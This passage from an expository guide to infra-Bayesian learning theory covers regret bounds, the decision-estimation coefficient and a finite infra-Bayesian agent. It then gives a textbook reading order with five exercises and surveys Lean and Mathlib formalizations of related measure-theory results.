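An action can also stand for a policy that lasts a whole episode. For episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, Appel and Kosoy obtain a regret bound of order H√(S³AT) over T episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The previous bound was of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds S⁷A/H⁶. With H = 10 and A = 4, this threshold is 40 episodes for 10 states and 400 million for 100 states. For robust linear bandits, regret again grows like √T, and its dependence on the dimension Z of the model class falls from Z² to Z. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and it is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √T regret in the episodic problem.

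The proofs use the decision-estimation coefficient to balance reward against information. Let M̄ be the learner's current estimate and p the learner's distribution over actions. An opponent assigns weights that sum to at most 1 to models in the class. The opponent wants models whose maximin value is high compared with the reward that M̄ predicts for p, but their average squared distance from M̄ can be at most ε². The coefficient is the opponent's best result when the learner chooses p to minimize it.

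The distance is one-sided. It is 0 if every distribution allowed by M̄ is also allowed by M, since the data could then have come from M. Although the resulting upper and lower bounds don't match, they determine which classes allow regret to grow like a power of T with exponent below 1.

Three assumptions are topological. Credal sets are closed, which ensures that worst cases exist. The class of models is compact in the result that replaces the limit ε² with a price λ per unit of squared distance:

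dec_ε = min over λ > 0 of (max(dec_λ, 0) + λε²).

Here dec_ε is the coefficient with the constraint and dec_λ is the one with the penalty. This formula does not need compactness if we write suprema and infima in place of maxima and minima. For each p, the opponent maximises a linear function of the weights under one linear constraint. Setting all weights to 0 satisfies the constraint strictly, so Lagrange duality holds without compactness.

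Appel and Kosoy use the Hellinger distance, which gives the same topology as total variation, although they had earlier argued for the weak topology. For coins with biases 0.50 and 0.51, the squared Hellinger distance is about 0.00005 for one flip and 0.005 for 100 flips, but 1 for an infinite sequence. They can use this distance because each round or episode is finite. The argument for the weak topology therefore applies to beliefs about an endless future, not to every part of learning theory.

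### A finite implementation

Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent stores its beliefs as a finite list of a-measures, the extreme points of the set of minimal points. It can represent a known environment by one a-measure, average several hypotheses with prior weights, or combine them without weights and take the worst case. The update is linear before rescaling, so it never creates new extreme points. When each hypothesis has one minimal point and all uncertainty is probabilistic, the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian.

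This agent chose the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem, where the classical agents did worse. It also had lower worst-case regret under Knightian uncertainty, which is a useful check on the implementation, but that criterion favours an agent designed for worst cases. We can't infer from this result how the agents would compare under a different criterion or in problems with lasting state.

The experiments need only ordinary arithmetic, not topology. A set given by a finite list of extreme points is automatically closed, and its worst case is the smallest of finitely many numbers. We can also find minimal points by direct calculation.

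But finite lists can become very long. Averaging ten hypotheses with two extreme points each can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. In the running example, a fixed policy faces 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories at which the environment sets a chance during the first three steps. At an extreme point, each chance is at one end of its interval, so the credal set has 2⁷ = 128 extreme points. For ten steps, the number is 2¹⁰²³. Working backwards from the last step gives the worst case without listing the extreme points, but this requires a structure that not every credal set has.

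### Are finite models enough?

For a fixed discount factor γ and ordinary environments, a finite model can approximate the infinite one arbitrarily well. If we set all rewards after step N to 0, each policy's worst-case value falls by at most γᴺ, so the best policy in the shortened problem loses at most γᴺ in the original. Real agents also have finite memories and lifetimes, so a finite model seems to describe them more accurately.

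However, a theorem that holds at every finite horizon may hold for reasons that depend on the horizon. The waiting game, for example, has a best policy for every deadline but no best policy without a deadline. Someone who studied only the game with a fixed deadline might wrongly conclude that agents always have a best policy.

We can state the useful part of the infinite assumptions in finite terms. The continuity condition on predictors becomes a requirement that, for each tolerance ε, the same bound on lookahead works for every horizon H. This excludes the predictor that checks all H rounds. An engineer with a fixed deadline may not need this requirement, but learning results do because they concern the limit as γ approaches 1, where the number of steps that matter grows without bound.

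## Textbooks and a reading order

A reader who knows linear algebra and some analysis can prepare for the papers by two routes. The short route is enough for finite sets of actions and observations, where the space of histories is compact. The full route adds Polish spaces, which are needed for real-valued observations. The short route should come first even for someone who plans to take the full one, because many arguments on Polish spaces use tightness to reduce the problem to a compact one.

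### The short route

The first stage is metric spaces, and N. L. Carothers's *Real Analysis* (2000) is an accessible introduction. Chapters 3 to 5 introduce metrics, open and closed sets and continuity, and chapters 7 and 8 cover completeness and compactness. Chapter 12 proves the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which gives conditions under which every continuous function on a compact space is a uniform limit of functions from a smaller class. Infra-Bayesian proofs often need this theorem to extend results from Lipschitz utilities to all continuous ones.

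The second stage is measure and probability. The usual choices are Richard Dudley's *Real Analysis and Probability* (second edition, 2002), Olav Kallenberg's *Foundations of Modern Probability* (third edition, 2021) and Vladimir Bogachev's two-volume *Measure Theory* (2007). Dudley is probably the best for self-study because it also covers most of what comes later. Chapters 3 and 4, on measures and integrals, are enough to start with. Kallenberg is terser and works better as a reference, and Bogachev's second volume is the most thorough on measures in topological spaces.

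The opening sections of *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* introduce kernels more gently than Kallenberg does. They start with a two-state example in which good weather follows a good day with probability 0.8 and a bad day with probability 0.4. They use "composition-product" for joining a distribution over the past to a kernel for the next observation, which many books call a "product" or a "composition". For the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, Marion follows Theorem 8.24 in Kallenberg and recommends Proposition 10.6.1 in Donald Cohn's *Measure Theory* (2013) for a more detailed proof with constant kernels.

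Free notes can replace a textbook for the third stage, convergence of measures, if the space is compact. Schmitzer covers measures as functionals, weak-* compactness and the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance, all on compact metric spaces. Schmitzer proves Kantorovich duality using convex conjugates, so the proof is also good practice for the duality between infradistributions and sets of a-measures. Kent and Mercer summarise chapter 7 of Gerald Folland's *Real Analysis* (second edition, 1999) in seven pages, but refer to Folland for many of the proofs.

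For minimax theorems, *Elementary Proof for Sion's Minimax Theorem* (Komiya, 1988) is only three pages long. *Lecture 2. Von Neumann–Sion minimax theorem* (Delatte, 2022) gives a longer proof that uses a covering lemma from the previous lecture.

This route does not prepare readers for the results on Polish spaces, including compact almost-support and the construction of an infinite horizon from infrakernels with real-valued observations, or for most of the control literature on measurable policies.

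### Where Gelb's sequence fits

Gelb's 2025 posts form a sequence called *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, and they belong alongside the short route. The sequence has five parts:

| Part | Subject | Read it after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Motivation, including a thought experiment about Dutch-booking Bayesians | Nothing |
| 2 | Environments, policies, regret, traps and learnability | Compactness |
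| 3 | Credal sets, infrakernels, causal laws and infra-Bayesian learnability | The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance |
| 4 | Decision processes whose transitions are credal sets | Part 3 |
| 5 | Sets of measures with total mass below 1, and Newcomb-like problems | Parts 3 and 4 |

The proofs are in separate posts. The part 2 proofs are a good first test because they use little beyond product topologies and Tychonoff's theorem. The part 3 proofs need the density of Lipschitz functions and the fact that the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance gives the weak-* topology. That distance is the one to use throughout part 3, not total variation.

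Part 4 is less abstract than readers might expect from its position. It includes an algorithm for finite horizons that requires only finite sums to follow, and it connects these decision processes to stochastic games. Readers who then turn to Appel and Kosoy's 2020 posts will find the opposite sign convention. Those posts maximise the smallest expected utility, whereas Gelb minimises the largest expected loss.

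### The full route

The next book is Patrick Billingsley's *Convergence of Probability Measures* (second edition, 1999). Only the first chapter is essential here, because much of the rest concerns processes in continuous time. K. R. Parthasarathy's *Probability Measures on Metric Spaces* (1967) is older and drier, but its second chapter covers the space of measures itself, which is needed for a theory of sets of beliefs. The free notes *Weak convergence of measures* are a quicker introduction to tightness and Prokhorov's theorem.

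After that, readers can choose sources as they need them. Alexander Kechris's *Classical Descriptive Set Theory* (1995) is the standard source on Polish and standard Borel spaces. Cédric Villani's *Optimal Transport* (2009) proves Kantorovich duality for spaces far more general than compact ones. Readers interested in credal sets can follow it with *Case Studies in Generalized Kantorovich-Rubinstein Duality* (2025), which proves a similar duality for a distance between convex sets of distributions.

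*Infinite Dimensional Analysis* by Charalambos Aliprantis and Kim Border (third edition, 2006) covers convex duality and set-valued maps, called correspondences in the book. A belief function is a correspondence from policies to measures. The book's separation theorems are particularly useful because the duality theorem for infradistributions needs a version of the Hahn–Banach theorem for the weak-* topology, and many introductions prove the theorem only for normed spaces.

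*Stochastic Optimal Control* by Dimitri Bertsekas and Steven Shreve (1978) explains why choosing an optimal action at every state may not produce a measurable policy. Readers can leave it until they come across universally measurable policies in a paper.

The following table matches the main theorems to places in these books:

| Topic | Where to read it |
|---|---|
| Measures from one-step kernels | Kallenberg, Theorem 8.24 |
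| Measures from finite-horizon distributions | Dudley, section 12.1 |
| Measures as functionals | Dudley, section 7.4; Folland, chapter 7 |
| Regular conditional probabilities | Dudley, section 10.2 |
| Portmanteau and Prokhorov theorems | Billingsley, sections 2 and 5 |
| Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality | Dudley, section 11.8; Villani, Theorem 5.10 |
| Transport distances and weak convergence | Villani, Theorem 6.9 |
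| Making a Borel set clopen | Kechris, section 13 |
| Hausdorff distance, separation theorems and correspondences | Aliprantis and Border, chapters 3, 5 and 17 |
| Measurable policies | Bertsekas and Shreve, chapters 7 to 9 |

Even the full route doesn't prepare a reader for everything in infra-Bayesianism. The regret bounds draw on bandit theory, Appel's later work uses domain theory, and AIXI relies on algorithmic information theory. Kosoy's *learning theoretic agenda reading list* covers two of these. It recommends parts II, III, V and VIII of *Bandit Algorithms* by Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári for bandit theory, and Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* for AIXI.

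Kosoy uses the list with researchers in the MATS training programme and keeps it more or less up to date, but warns that some entries may not be the best sources. Its analysis and probability readings are lighter than those in the full route. They are chapters 1 to 4 of Erwin Kreyszig's *Introductory Functional Analysis with Applications* and chapters 4 to 6 of Rick Durrett's *Probability*. The list doesn't specify an edition of Durrett, and those chapters cover martingales, Markov chains and ergodic theorems in the fifth edition (2019), but random walks, martingales and Markov chains in the fourth (2010).

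Kosoy also recorded *video lectures on the learning theoretic agenda* for the programme's Winter 2024 group. They complement the reading list, though Kosoy apologises for the sound quality.

### Five exercises

The fourth exercise belongs to the full route, and the short route is enough for the others.

1. Suppose the reward for step t depends on the history through step t + 3. Show that normalised discounted utility has Lipschitz constant γ⁻³, which is about 1.37 for γ = 0.9, and find rewards for which no smaller constant works. This tests fluency with the history distance.

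2. Use the Stone–Weierstrass theorem to show that the Lipschitz functions on a compact metric space are dense in the continuous functions. The distance to a fixed point is a useful example of a Lipschitz function. This tests whether the reader can check the hypotheses of an abstract theorem.

3. Let every action be 0. Let μ give probability 1/2 each to the observation sequences 000… and 111…, and let ν give probability 1/2 each to 0111… and 1000…. Find a transport plan with expected distance γ, and a utility with Lipschitz constant 1 whose expectations under μ and ν differ by γ. Together they prove that the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance is γ. The skill is using each side of a duality to certify the other.

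4. Let observations be whole numbers. Find a class of environments that produces a tight family of measures under one policy and a non-tight family under another. It is enough to have one lever that always gives 0 and another that gives n in the nth environment. This tests whether the reader treats tightness as a property of measures on histories, which depend on the policy.

5. Suppose a family of policies, one for each γ, doesn't learn some law in a countable class. It is tempting to say that its regret under that law tends to a positive limit as γ approaches 1. Explain why the limit may not exist, then use a sequence of discount factors to show that a family of Bayes-optimal policies for a non-dogmatic prior can't fail in this way if the class is learnable. This tests care with limits, which are easy to mishandle in learning theory.

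### Machine-checked proofs

Several of the general theorems now have computer-checked proofs, most of them in Mathlib, the main mathematical library for the proof assistant Lean.

| Theorem | Where | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Portmanteau and Prokhorov theorems | Isabelle, another proof assistant | June 2024 |
| Ionescu-Tulcea theorem | Mathlib | March 2025 |
| Disintegration | Mathlib | By October 2025 |
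| Sion's minimax theorem | Mathlib | After September 2025 |
| Tight families have compact closure | Mathlib | Proposed in December 2025 |
| Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality | A separate Lean project | July 2026 |

The first row is Hirata's work in *The Lévy-Prokhorov Metric* (2024). For the second, Marion announced in *Formalization paper on probability theory* (2025) on 29 March that the last piece had reached Mathlib that week.

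Sion's theorem had two independent Lean proofs before it entered Mathlib. Meiburg (*Sion's Minimax*, 2025) was preparing to submit one in September when Antoine Chambert-Loir and Anatole Dedecker replied that they had already finished another. The Mathlib version follows Komiya's argument, so a learner can read his three-page proof alongside the code.

Gouëzel (2025), in *Prokhorov theorem #32701*, proposed the Lean proof of Prokhorov's theorem, which covers only the direction from tightness to compactness. The statement now in Mathlib assumes only that the space is Hausdorff, meaning that any two distinct points lie in disjoint open sets, so the space needs neither a metric nor a countable dense subset. Without a metric, however, compactness does not guarantee convergent subsequences.

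Miller (2026) needed the duality theorem for a problem in physics, found that Mathlib lacked it, and proved it in *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation*. The proof covers measures with finite expected distance from a fixed point, on any Polish space. It doesn't show that an optimal transport plan exists, so a learner still needs Schmitzer or Villani for that.

These libraries are most useful for questions about hypotheses. A formal statement lists every assumption, and it is easy to delete one and see where the proof stops compiling. In Mathlib's version of Sion's theorem, for example, the minimax and maximin values agree if one of the two sets is compact, but the theorem that both players have optimal strategies assumes that both sets are. A broken proof shows only that this argument used the assumption, so we still need a counterexample to show that the theorem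 requires it.

A proof that compiles can also prove the wrong statement. An AI system wrote Miller's proofs under a mathematician's direction, and at one stage a faulty definition made a key statement trivially true. The project still compiled, and the error was found only when a person read the definition. Mathlib can mislead beginners in a related way. It gives some operations on kernels the value 0 where they make no sense, so a formula can look more general than it is.

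For a first project, a learner could formalise the proof that a best policy exists for one known environment with finite alphabets and discounted utility. Mathlib already has the last step, that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. *RL Theory in Lean*, a library for reinforcement learning, shows how to use the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem to construct a measure on the paths of a Markov chain. The learner would still have to prove that expected utility varies continuously with the policy.
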